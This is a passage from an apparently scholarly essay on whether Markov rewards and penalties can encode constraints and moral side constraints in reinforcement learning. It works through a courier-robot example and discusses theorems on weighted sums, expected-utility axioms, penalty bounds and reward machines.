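The game between the robot and its opponent also suggests that, if a penalty fails because it is fixed, the designer can let it change in response to the robot's behaviour. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for a wide class of problems where the goal is to minimise a convex function of the policy's expected visits. The class includes constrained MDPs, imitation of an expert, and exploration that spreads visits as evenly as possible.

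Lemma 1 of the paper confirms the negative result. For some convex goals, no stationary reward has the same solutions, again because every reward has a deterministic optimum and some of these goals do not. The paper's algorithm therefore sets the reward anew in each round. A "cost player" chooses it based on the policies so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learner responds with a new policy. If both sides use suitable learning methods, the average of the policies approaches a solution, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds.

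Suppose the courier's penalty starts at 39, rises by 2 after a round in which stumbles exceed the cap, and falls by 2 after a round in which they are below it. At 39 the robot always takes the fence path and exceeds the cap, so the penalty rises to 41. At 41 it always takes the road and stays below the cap, so the penalty falls back to 39. The robot keeps switching, and its visits average half fence and half road. From these average visits, the designer can build a single policy that chooses between the two routes by tossing a coin.

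The average matters because no single round produces an acceptable solution. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a robot that either stumbles twice as often as the limit allows or never uses the fence path. Szepesvári proposes avoiding this by making the penalty adapt much faster than the policy. In his small simulation, the policy then settled at the right mixture, though slowly and with worrying oscillations. When the policy adapted faster instead, it kept swinging between the two extremes. He reports that nearly all papers that adapt the two at different speeds make the policy faster, and that he has not seen a complete proof that his own approach works.

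Zahavy and colleagues' result helps anyone training such a robot, because standard algorithms can handle most of the training. But it does not show that one Markov reward can state the goal. The penalty for a stumble depends on what the robot did in earlier rounds, as well as on its current state and action. The rule that adjusts the penalty must also include the 5 per cent limit, so the designer still has to state that limit separately from the reward.

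A related method keeps adjusting the penalty after training. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the desired policy, and its solution is to add the multipliers to the state. A courier whose state includes the current penalty can take the fence path when the penalty is 39 and the road when it is 41, and so alternate for as long as it works. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) instead records the accumulated violations in the state, and shows that large enough penalties then keep every optimal policy within the limits. Both methods change the decision process by adding information to the state, an approach that needs separate treatment.

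### Only weighted sums will do

The courier's designer tried one family of rewards, earnings minus a penalty. Skalse and Abate prove that, for test 3, this is the only family worth trying. They consider a designer who has k reward functions and some rule that ranks all policies on the basis of their k expected returns. Their Theorem 1 says that if any single Markov reward produces the same ranking in the same environment, then a weighted sum does:

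R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a).

Two policies with the same k returns must tie under the designer's rule, so they must also tie under R. Because returns are linear in expected visits, the return under R must then be a weighted sum of the k returns, plus perhaps a constant.

Skalse and Abate relate the theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people. Suppose the preferences of each member of a group, and of the group as a whole, fit expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The new theorem replaces people with reward functions and outcomes with trajectories. The extension takes some work because there can be infinitely many trajectories, and because policies in a given environment can produce only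 some of the conceivable gambles on them.

Harsanyi meant his theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, and a parallel argument poses a problem for fitting side constraints into a scalar reward. If each reward function represents the interests of one garden owner, a single reward that depends only on those interests has to add them up with fixed weights. A large enough gain to one owner can then offset a loss to another, which is the balancing between persons that Nozick rejected.

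Skalse and Abate define a constrained objective that ranks policies that violate the limit by how close they come to meeting it, and policies that meet it by their task return. In the courier's case, a policy ranks higher as q falls from 1 to 0.5, because stumbles become rarer, and lower as q falls further, because earnings drop, so the ranking peaks at q = 0.5. A weighted sum of earnings and stumbles is linear in q, so it cannot have a peak there. Their Corollary 5 states that no scalar reward reproduces the constrained ranking except in three degenerate cases: no policy meets the limit, so only the constraint reward matters; every policy meets it, so only the task reward matters; or the two rewards rank all policies identically.

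The corollary wrongly includes among its exceptions the case in which the best achievable score exactly equals the threshold. A robot under an absolute prohibition that it can obey falls under this case, because its score is minus the expected number of breaches, the threshold is 0, and some policies reach it. Suppose the robot can earn 6 on the main road, earn 5 on a back road, or take the fence path. Only the fence path involves stumbles, which breach the prohibition. Mixing it half and half with either road gives the same expected number of stumbles, so the constrained objective ranks the two mixtures equal. A scalar reward can do this only if it gives the two roads the same value, but the objective ranks the main road higher because it earns more. An absolute prohibition combined with a task therefore also fails test 3 whenever the compliant policies differ in earnings.

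The designer might prefer a lexicographic objective, which compares policies by stumbles alone and uses earnings only to break exact ties. This objective distinguishes the two mixtures, but a scalar reward still cannot express it. A robot that takes the fence path with any positive probability, and otherwise uses the main road, must rank below one that always uses the back road. The objective also requires the main road to beat the back road, so the main road must have the higher reward. But then a small enough chance of taking the fence path will not cancel that advantage, and the first robot will rank above the second. Corollary 2 shows that lexicographic objectives in general have no scalar equivalent if at least two of the rewards matter. A reward does not matter in this sense if it gives all policies the same return, or if it ranks them in the same order as another reward or in exactly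 the reverse order.

These two failures are milder than the failure of the 5 per cent cap, which already fails test 2. They arise only when comparing policies that break the rule with very small probability, so a designer who only wants the best policy to be right may not mind them. But such policies are common in practice, because many learning methods give every action some small probability.

### The axioms behind a scalar reward

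The results so far show which rankings a reward can reproduce. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* asks what conditions someone's preferences must meet for a Markov reward to represent them. Bowling and colleagues treat goals as preferences over gambles on histories and start from the four axioms John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to found expected utility theory. Let A, B and C be any such gambles, and let pA + (1 − p)C be the gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

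- **Completeness.** Either A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** For any p strictly between 0 and 1, A is at least as good as B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.
- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then for some p the gamble pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.

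Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them through its expected value. This is enough for a reward that may depend on the whole history. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that putting the same first step t in front of two gambles multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1:

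u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

An axiom about preferences should not presuppose a utility function, so they rearrange the equation until each side is the utility of a single gamble. The axiom then reads

(1/(1 + γ(t)))(t·A) + (γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)))B ~ (1/(1 + γ(t)))(t·B) + (γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)))A,

where ~ means "exactly as good as". It is easiest to grasp when γ(t) = 1. Suppose the robot faces either a run of easy deliveries or a run of hard ones, with equal probability, and must wait at a level crossing before one of the two. The axiom requires indifference about which run the wait precedes, since the chance of waiting is a half either way.

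Their Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h, with the empty history worth 0 and expected utility representing the preferences. The central step of the proof is short. Call the utility of the one-step history t its reward, and apply the fifth axiom with h as A and the empty history as B. The equation follows at once. The current version of the paper comes with a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It also gives an efficient procedure that constructs the reward and the discount by comparing gambles.

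The theorem improves on two earlier ones. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, was the first to analyse the usual objectives of reinforcement learning in this way. He argued that a fixed discount factor cannot capture all preferences we might consider rational, and he added three axioms to the original ones to characterise a discount that varies with the state and action. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, needed to add only one, memorylessness, which requires that the comparison between two possible futures from the present state not depend on what has happened so far. Such preferences can be represented by giving each step a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. For a plain undiscounted sum of rewards, they need a stronger axiom, additivity. Bowling and colleagues prove that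 their axiom covers both cases, with γ(t) free to exceed 1 in the memoryless case and equal to 1 in the additive one.

### Which axiom each constraint breaks

The 5 per cent cap breaks independence, because mixing two options with the same third one can reverse the preference between them. Always taking the road is better than always taking the fence path, which the cap forbids. But when each option is mixed half and half with the road, the preference changes. The first mixture is still just the road, which earns 6. The second takes the fence path half the time, stays within the cap and earns 8, so it is better.

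The cap also breaks continuity. The half-and-half policy is better than the road, and the road is better than always taking the fence path. By continuity, some gamble between the half-and-half policy and "always fence" should be exactly as good as the road. But any such gamble with a positive chance of "always fence" stumbles on more than 5 per cent of deliveries and so ranks below the road, while the half-and-half policy by itself ranks above it. The value drops at the edge of the cap without passing through 6. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate both failures in an environment with four possible histories. (One history in their continuity example meets the limit although the argument needs one that does not. Exchanging it for another of the four repairs the example.)

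On its own, a ban on taking an action in a given state satisfies all the axioms, since a reward of −1 per breach represents it. If the ban is combined with a task and given absolute priority over it, the designer's preferences violate continuity, because no chance of more task reward makes up for even a slight chance of a breach. If the designer also ranks forbidden policies only by their breaches, ignoring task reward, the preferences violate independence too, as in the example of the main road and the back road. If the designer instead declines to compare forbidden policies at all, the preferences violate completeness.

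Norms that depend on history, such as the rule about crossing both gardens or neither, break temporal γ-indifference. So does a limit on the number of violations in each course of events, such as "no more than one stumble a week". Unlike the 5 per cent cap, this limit is either kept or broken in any given week, so a utility function over whole weeks can represent it and satisfy the first four axioms. The fifth fails because a stumble on Thursday is worse if the robot already stumbled on Monday. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, their returns differ only in scale and starting point. A designer therefore cannot make each further stumble count for more than the last by, say, squaring the return, because no Markov reward has that square as its return.

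The axioms do not cover rules about what remains possible. Bowling and colleagues define goals over histories, without reference to the environment, but the same history can satisfy such a rule in one town and break it in another, as in the walled yard example.

### Whether the constraint or the axiom is at fault

People who agree on all these theorems still draw opposite conclusions from them. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis looks restrictive for problems with limits on value. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs "do not always respect our notion of 'goals and purposes'". On their view, the hypothesis still holds for goals that satisfy the axioms. To decide between them, we have to ask whether a reasonable person could reject any of the axioms.

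A moral agent has the least reason to accept temporal γ-indifference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by arguing that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. This is plausible for chess but not for promises. The owner's permission this morning may have no effect on how the gate swings or where the robot's wheels go, so a state can omit it and still contain everything needed for prediction. The norm is sound, and arguably so is the axiom, provided the state records what matters morally as well as what matters causally.

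The continuity axiom is more contentious, since rejecting it means refusing to accept any additional risk of a violation, however small, for any gain, however large. Hausner dropped the axiom in 1953 to allow utilities with several ranked dimensions. The reply that rewards should be ranked by priority depends on whether dropping continuity is justified.

Independence has the best argument in its favour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh ask us to imagine that a coin has already been tossed to decide whether we get C (heads) or our own choice of A or B (tails), but we have not seen the result. Our choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so we should choose whichever of A and B we prefer. In the courier example, a dispatcher tosses a coin and sends the robot by road on heads, but lets it follow its own plan on tails. Before the toss, a plan to take the fence path has an overall risk of 5 per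 cent, which the cap permits. After the coin lands tails, the same plan has a risk of 10 per cent. If the robot applies the cap again at that point, it must abandon the plan. If it keeps to the plan, it has to justify the risk to the householder by citing a road delivery that did not happen.

When the limit exists to protect a particular person on a particular occasion, this argument seems right, and the cap is at fault. The designer can fix the cap by applying it to each action, so that the robot never takes an action with more than a 5 per cent risk of trespass. The fence path is then forbidden, and a scalar reward can express the rule. The robot stays on the road and earns 6. This version also removes the credit for days in the town centre. However, it does not stop small risks from adding up, because a robot could take a 4 per cent risk on every delivery for years.

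The argument for independence is weaker when the limit is about a rate. Suppose a company makes a thousand deliveries a day and has agreed with the neighbourhood that the expected number of stumbles will be no more than fifty. Sending half its robots along the fence is a sensible way to keep the agreement. The coin argument relies on only one of the two branches happening, but here both happen, and the deliveries by road keep the total down, so the company has no reason to judge each delivery as if it were the only one. The limit is reasonable, but no fixed reward per delivery can combine it with earnings. It is also a target for the number of trespasses, an approach to rights that Nozick contrasted with side constraints.

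## The reply that a large enough penalty is enough

Most of the rules a designer would give a courier robot are plain bans, such as "do not cross the garden" or "do not drive on the pavement". A reward of −1 per breach is enough to express a ban on its own, but the robot also has deliveries to make. The obvious reply to the negative theorems is to keep the task reward and subtract a penalty so large that no breach is worth it. This works for bans on actions, and the proof takes a few lines.

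### How large the penalty must be

Suppose that every state has at least one permitted action, that every task reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that the designer subtracts M each time the agent takes a forbidden action. At best, an agent that takes a forbidden action now collects the highest reward at this step and every later one, and never breaks the rule again. Its return is then

r_max/(1 − γ) − M.

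An agent that takes only permitted actions from now on gets at least

r_min/(1 − γ).

The forbidden action is therefore strictly worse if

M > (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

This holds in every state, so no optimal policy takes a forbidden action in any state it reaches. Compliant policies never incur the penalty, so their ranking depends only on the other rewards. The optimal policies are therefore exactly the compliant policies with the most reward.

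The courier's rewards range from 6 to 10, so with γ = 0.95 the bound is 4/0.05 = 80. If each crossing gains only 4 and incurs the penalty every time, any penalty above 4 is enough. The bound of 80 covers the worst case, in which a single breach raises the reward permanently. Suppose that crossing the garden once gets the robot a gate pass that raises the reward for this delivery and all later ones from 6 to 10. The pass adds 4 × 20 = 80 in discounted reward, so a penalty of 79 would not deter the robot.

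The bound depends on the range of rewards and the discount factor, but not on the map. One penalty therefore works in every town where the robot always has a permitted action, including towns the designer has never seen. The bound rises as the robot gives more weight to future rewards, to 400 at γ = 0.99 and 4,000 at γ = 0.999.

### Forbidden outcomes

Designers often know which outcomes to forbid but not which actions lead to them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give the example of a car that approaches a pedestrian too fast to stop. It has not hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. They call such a state irrecoverable. They assume that actions have deterministic effects, and that a violation follows within some number of steps, k, of the agent entering an irrecoverable state. After the violation, the agent stays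 in the unsafe state forever and loses C at every step.

An agent that takes an unsafe action thus collects at most r_max for k steps and −C from then on. An agent that stays safe gets at least r_min at every step. Comparing the two returns gives the condition

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᵏ − r_max.

For the courier with γ = 0.95 and k = 10, the right-hand side is about −3.3, so losing the job deters the robot without any added penalty. Ten more deliveries at 10 each are worth about 80, whereas a robot that keeps its job earns at least 120. With k = 50, C must exceed 42 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 840 at the time of the violation. A longer delay requires a larger penalty because discounting shrinks the penalty while the robot goes on earning.

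In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove a similar result for a single penalty on failure. If failure always occurs within a bounded time once it becomes unavoidable, then some finite penalty, and any larger one, makes every optimal controller both safe and as good at the task as any safe controller can be. They explain that forbidding failure removes the actions that lead to states where failure is unavoidable. This leaves an ordinary MDP in which the agent never has to incur the penalty.

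In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses reward while it travels to the far end and gains reward while it falls off the edge. With the example's settings, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, and about 295 if it lasts five.

In another example, the size of the penalty needed depends on the task reward. A satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns a reward of 1 in its intended orbit and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty keeps it safe. If it earns 1 for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty has to be 111. If it instead loses reward for moving fast and using its thruster, the penalty has to be 136. A designer who adjusts the task reward may therefore make a sufficient penalty too small without noticing.

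### The smallest weight that works

A penalty that covers the worst case is usually larger than necessary, so some researchers compute the smallest one that works. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, set out to design environments that guarantee an agent will learn to behave ethically while pursuing its own objective. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the reward in such an environment as

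R = R₀ + w(R_N + R_E).

R₀ is the task reward, R_N is negative when the agent breaks a norm, and R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. The designer looks for a weight w that gives every optimal policy the highest possible ethical return while disturbing the agent's learning as little as possible.

To find the weight, the designer first computes the policies that are optimal for at least one value of w. The designer then takes the two with the highest ethical returns and finds the weight at which they tie. Under any larger weight, the more ethical of the two is optimal. For the courier with one garden and γ = 0.95, never crossing yields earnings of 120 and an ethical return of 0, while always crossing yields earnings of 200 and an ethical return of −20. They tie at w = (200 − 120)/20 = 4, a twentieth of the general bound.

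The standard test environment for this method is a public civility game. Two agents walk to work, and one of them finds rubbish in its way. It can throw the rubbish aside, which hurts the other agent if that agent happens to be standing there, or it can take the time to carry the rubbish to a bin. The norm forbids hitting the other agent, and using the bin earns a reward of 1 as a praiseworthy act. The most ethical policy always uses the bin. It has a task return of 0.59 and an ethical return of 0.24. The runner-up never hits anyone but uses the bin less often, with returns of 1.43 and 0.12. They tie at

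w = (1.43 − 0.59)/(0.24 − 0.12) = 7.

With a weight just above the threshold, a standard learning algorithm converged on the most ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. But the second most ethical policy also obeys the prohibition. The weight of 7 makes the agent also do a good deed that no norm requires, so a designer who wanted only the side constraint could choose a lower weight.

A successor paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), handles several moral values at once. In its example, an autonomous vehicle balances safety, comfort and its own objective of reaching a destination, and learns different behaviour depending on how the designer orders these values.

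To compute the smallest weight, the designer must know the environment well enough to work out the best policies in it, which is much more than the general bound requires. A designer who knows that much could almost write down the desired policy directly. The guarantee also requires at least one fully ethical policy, much as the general bound requires a permitted action in every state.

### The risk that a penalty accepts

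So far the agent could always avoid a violation, but on the fence path violations happen by chance. With a penalty of M per stumble, the path is worth 10 − pM and the road is worth 6, so the robot takes the path whenever pM is below 4.

A penalty of M = 100 is well above the bound of 80 and reliably prevents the robot from crossing the garden on purpose. But the robot still accepts any risk of trespassing below 4 per cent per delivery. At p = 0.039 it takes the path every time, and after a hundred deliveries the chance that it has trespassed at least once is 98 per cent.

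Every finite penalty M thus implies an acceptable level of risk, even if the designer never considered one. That level is the gain from the risky action divided by M, so it rises with the gain. If the path saved the robot 40 instead of 4, a penalty of 100 would allow a 40 per cent chance of trespass. A penalty above the bound protects the garden as a property rule would if the robot chooses whether to trespass, because it will never choose to. But the same penalty acts as a liability rule when trespass is a matter of chance, since the robot takes the risk whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty.

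The designer can put the penalty on taking the fence path instead of on the stumble, and the bound then applies again. But the designer must then decide in advance which actions are too risky. Setting that limit openly seems better than letting the ratio of two rewards determine it, though the penalty doesn't help the designer set it.

An absolutist might want strict priority, under which the robot refuses the fence path at any p above zero if another route has no risk. For any particular p, a penalty above 4/p is enough. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference between their expected numbers of violations. A large enough penalty M makes even that difference outweigh any difference in earnings, so these policies rank as they would under strict priority. But no single M works in every environment, because another town may have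 a fence path with a risk below 4/M.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a formula that shows this dependence, for tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. Their penalty is

(r_max − r_min) × D/C.

D is the longest time that any policy takes, on average, to reach an end state. C, which they call controllability, is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of ending safely, leaving aside changes that make none. For a single delivery by road or fence path, D is 1 and C is p, so the formula gives 4/p again. As the agent's choices have less influence on whether it ends safely, C approaches zero and the penalty grows without limit. (Their theorem adds that every smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, which is too strong. An agent that earns 1 at the goal and nothing at the unsafe state will choose the goal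 without any penalty.)

Thomas and colleagues sketch a version of their bound that allows for chance. An action counts as safe if the agent can keep the probability of an eventual violation below p. Every other action leads to a violation within k steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. The proof then requires qγᵏ to be greater than p. But they note that q may be no larger than p, in which case no penalty satisfies their condition when rewards are positive. The argument works only if unsafe actions are clearly riskier than safe ones. A clear difference is needed because, if gains vary from one delivery to the next, a penalty that deters the robot from a 4.1 per cent risk on a lucrative job will also deter it from a 3.9 per cent risk on a poor one.

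### Why the negative theorems still stand

The success of penalties is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that priority rules have no scalar equivalent, because the bound on M is a result about test 1. The bound guarantees that the best compliant policy is optimal, but it guarantees little about how the reward ranks the other policies.

Suppose the acceptable set contains every policy that obeys the ban. The strict reading of test 2 requires all of these policies to tie, but they don't, because some earn more than others. The looser reading requires only that each of them beat every policy that breaks the ban. Some finite penalty achieves this, but it may have to be far larger than 80. An obedient robot that always takes the worst-paid jobs has a return of 120. A robot that takes the best-paid jobs and crosses a garden once, after fifty deliveries, has a return of 200 − 0.95⁵⁰M, so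 the obedient robot ranks higher only if the penalty M is above about 1,040.

Every penalty fails test 3, as the earlier example of the main road (6) and the back road (5) implies. With M = 100, a robot that takes the main road but crosses the garden on one delivery in 200 averages

0.995 × 6 + 0.005 × (10 − 100) = 5.52.

This is more than the 5 that a robot gets if it always takes the back road and never trespasses. If M is raised to 10,000, the trespasser still comes out ahead if it crosses less than once in about 10,000 deliveries.

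If training stops short of an optimal policy, a designer who picks the robot with the higher score would pick the trespasser. How serious this is depends on how close to optimal the robot is. Let M₀ be a penalty that is already sufficient, and let J* be the best return that a compliant policy can achieve. Under M₀, no policy does better than J*. Raising the penalty to M costs a policy a further M − M₀ for each expected breach, counting later breaches for less, as usual. A policy with v expected breaches therefore has a return of at most J* − (M − M₀)v. If training ends within ε of J*, then

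v ≤ ε/(M − M₀).

With M₀ = 80, M = 180 and a shortfall of 2, v is at most 0.02. All deliveries together have a discounted weight of 20, so this is a rate of at most one breach per thousand deliveries. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove related results for an agent that is penalized when a safety mechanism has to intervene. They show that both optimal and near-optimal policies are safe.

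This is a good reason to set the penalty well above the minimum. However, the guarantee depends on the shortfall ε, and a larger penalty can make the task harder to learn, which increases ε.

No penalty helps with the rule about crossing both gardens or neither, since neither crossing is a breach in itself.

### What large penalties cost in training

Suppose M = 10,000 and the robot skids off the main road into a hedge once in 100,000 deliveries. This risk lowers the main road's average reward by 0.1 to 5.9, which is still better than the back road's 5. Suppose also that the robot estimates the value of each route by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. A single skid then lowers its estimate for the main road by 1,000, and it takes 66 main-road trips without a skid for that estimate to exceed the back road's again. If the robot takes the main road on only one delivery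 in a hundred during this time, the estimate will take thousands of deliveries to recover.

Experiments show the same tension. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents to cross a small grid with a lava square, where a quarter of moves went astray at random, and varied the lava penalty from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced policies that ended in the lava too often, and large ones slowed learning. Thomas and colleagues trained simulated walking and running robots, for which a violation was usually a fall. Larger values of C led to fewer falls during training, but the robots' performance improved more slowly.

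Both groups also report good results when the algorithm sets the penalty. Thomas and colleagues' method, which updates C from their formula during training, matched or exceeded the returns of several other safe learning methods with a fraction of the violations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' agent estimates the penalty from the best and worst values it has seen so far. In a harder navigation task, it failed much less often than agents trained with two constrained methods whose limit was zero, but it also collected less reward. So a penalty can work better in practice than an explicit constraint, even when the constraint more accurately describes what the designer wants.

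Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can discourage exploration and make the problem numerically unstable, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Their proof treats the values of safe and unsafe states as independent, but a neural network that lowers its estimate for an unsafe state may also lower its estimates for nearby safe states. Nobody has shown that a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

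The most direct evidence about ethical rules comes from *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026). They trained agents in Craftax, an open-ended survival game, under rules such as a ban on killing harmless creatures. An agent without the rule killed at least one in 95 per cent of episodes and scored 37.1, with each killing worth about 2.5 points. With a fixed penalty of 10, the agent killed in about 1 per cent of episodes and scored 31.8. Agents trained with other strict methods lost about as much, roughly 16 per cent of the score, so most of the loss seems to come from obeying the rule and not from a side effect of the penalty. With a tenth of that penalty, which was less than the gain from a killing, the agent killed in 76 per cent of episodes.

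The same experiment shows a limit of fixed penalties when the rule allows some violations. Singh and colleagues trained another agent to kill at most once per episode, using a reward that depended on what it had already done in the episode. It killed more than once in 0.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 13.8 per cent for the agent with the weak penalty, although their average scores were close, at 34.2 and 35.3. A fixed penalty is the same for the second killing as for the first, so it cannot express a rule that allows one killing but not two.

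*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that convenience is not a sufficient reason "to soften a non-negotiable requirement into a fixed trade-off". It concedes that fixed penalties fit standard training methods and often work well enough, and that training with explicit constraints may oscillate or even diverge. The objection has less force against a ban on actions that the agent can always obey, because an optimal agent will never violate such a ban if the penalty is above the bound. It matters more for penalties on accidents, where even an optimal agent will accept some risk of a violation if the reward is high enough.

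## The reply that the state should record the relevant history

A designer can turn "do not cross without the owner's permission" into a plain ban by adding the owner's answer to the state. The robot at the gate is then in one of two states, with permission or without it, and the rule bans crossing in the second. A large enough penalty enforces this ban like any other. The same reply applies to every counterexample that depends on the past, because whether a reward is Markov depends on the choice of state. The negative theorems assume a fixed state. People who give this reply accept the theorems and say that the designer chose a state that records too little.

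In the extreme case, the state is the whole history so far. If u is the designer's utility function over histories, the change in utility when step t follows history h is then a Markov reward:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Over n steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(h₀).

An agent that maximises the expected sum therefore maximises expected utility. If the learner discounts by γ, the designer must divide the reward for step k by γᵏ⁻¹, which at γ = 0.9 makes the hundredth reward about 34,000 times larger. Bowling and colleagues call this way of saving the reward hypothesis trivial. Such a reward would also be nearly useless for learning, because a learner improves by returning to a state and trying something else there, and a whole history never recurs. With two routes at each gate, there are over a billion histories after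 thirty gates.

### How much memory a norm needs

Most norms depend on very little of the past. For the rule that the courier must cross both gardens or neither, the state at the second gate needs only one extra bit, which records whether the courier crossed at the first. If the designer sets the reward to 0 for repeating the first choice and −1 for switching, the optimal policies are exactly those that cross both gardens or neither. The sum that ruled out every reward in the original problem no longer applies, because the second crossing now has two rewards, one for each value of the bit.

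The same bit helps with the rule that the robot may cross either garden but not both. In the original problem, no Markov reward could favour each single crossing over crossing neither and still discourage crossing both. With the bit added, suppose the robot earns 6 by road and 10 by garden, and loses 10 if it crosses the second garden after the first. With γ = 0.9, crossing only the first garden has a return of 81, crossing only the second 79, crossing neither 60 and crossing both 53. The robot therefore does best by crossing only the first garden.

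The task "always move the same direction" needs a memory with five values, one for each direction and one for the start. If two customers take turns at the first delivery, the robot needs one bit for whose turn it is. Bowling and colleagues report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the XOR counterexample from the original paper. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (2022) suggests using the test for whether a reward exists to detect a state that leaves out information the task needs. If the linear program finds no such reward, the designer adds one bit to the state and runs it again.

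A longer memory does not help with every constraint. A robot that counts its stumbles can stop using the fence path after a set number of them, but this limits actual stumbles and doesn't enforce the 5 per cent cap on their probability. Memory also doesn't help the robot parked in the walled yard, because its whole history doesn't show whether the gate has locked.

### Working out the memory from a formula

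Choosing the extra state by hand takes some ingenuity, especially if it has to be small. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) automated the choice in *Rewarding Behaviors*. They wanted to reward a robot for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it, and wrote such conditions in a temporal logic about the past, with operators for "previously", "once", "always so far" and "since".

In this logic, the owner's leave is in force if she has not withdrawn it *since* she gave it. To find out what the state must record, Bacchus and colleagues work backwards one step at a time, which they call regression. Leave is in force now if

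- the owner gives it now, or
- it was in force one step ago and she does not withdraw it now.

The state only needs to record whether permission was in force one step ago, which takes one bit. For every formula that carries a reward, the algorithm works out which part of the past still matters. It labels each state with that information and produces an ordinary MDP. An optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the original problem.

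### A reward machine for the owner's leave

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, put the memory in a separate device, a finite automaton that follows events and issues the rewards. The designer specifies a list of events, such as "the owner gives leave", and a labelling function that determines which events occur in each step of the environment. The machine has a finite set of states of its own, a starting state and possibly some terminal ones. Two rules complete it, one for the next machine state and one for the reward. Each step then runs as follows:

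1. The agent chooses an action on the basis of the environment's state and the machine's state.
2. The environment moves to its next state.
3. The labelling function picks out the events that occurred.
4. The machine issues a reward and moves to its next state, both of which depend on its current state and the events.

In the paper's example, an office robot receives a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the robot reaches the coffee, then stays in its second until the robot reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode without a reward.

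The leave norm also needs two machine states. The machine starts each day in "no leave":

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leave | Owner gives leave | Leave | 0 |
| No leave | Robot crosses | No leave | −M |
| Leave | Robot crosses | Leave | 0 |
| Leave | Owner withdraws leave, or the day ends | No leave | 0 |

Any other event keeps the machine in its current state and brings no reward. The designer adds these rewards to the courier's earnings. If the owner's leave covers only one crossing, the designer changes the third row so that the machine returns to "no leave" afterwards.

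The same crossing receives a penalty of M on one day and none on another, so the environment's state alone doesn't determine the reward. The reward is Markov in pairs of an environment state and a machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that these pairs form an ordinary MDP, so the results about penalties still apply. With γ = 0.95, any M above 80 stops the robot from entering the garden without permission in every town where it can always take the road.

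An agent that knows the machine's rules can also work out, after each real step, what reward it would have received from every other machine state, and learn from those imagined steps too. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced this method to speed up learning, and they prove that a standard algorithm for small problems still converges to an optimal policy, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. The method is also useful for norms, because it lets the robot learn about trespassing without doing it. When the robot crosses with leave, it also learns that the same crossing without leave would have brought a penalty of M.

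A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count without limit. The rule "Cross at most three times a day" needs only a few machine states, but "Cross no more often than the owner has invited you" needs an unlimited tally if invitations can accumulate without limit. Rules about debts and favours have the same form. The designer can cap the tally, or store it as a number in the environment's state and accept an infinite state space.

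### Restraining bolts

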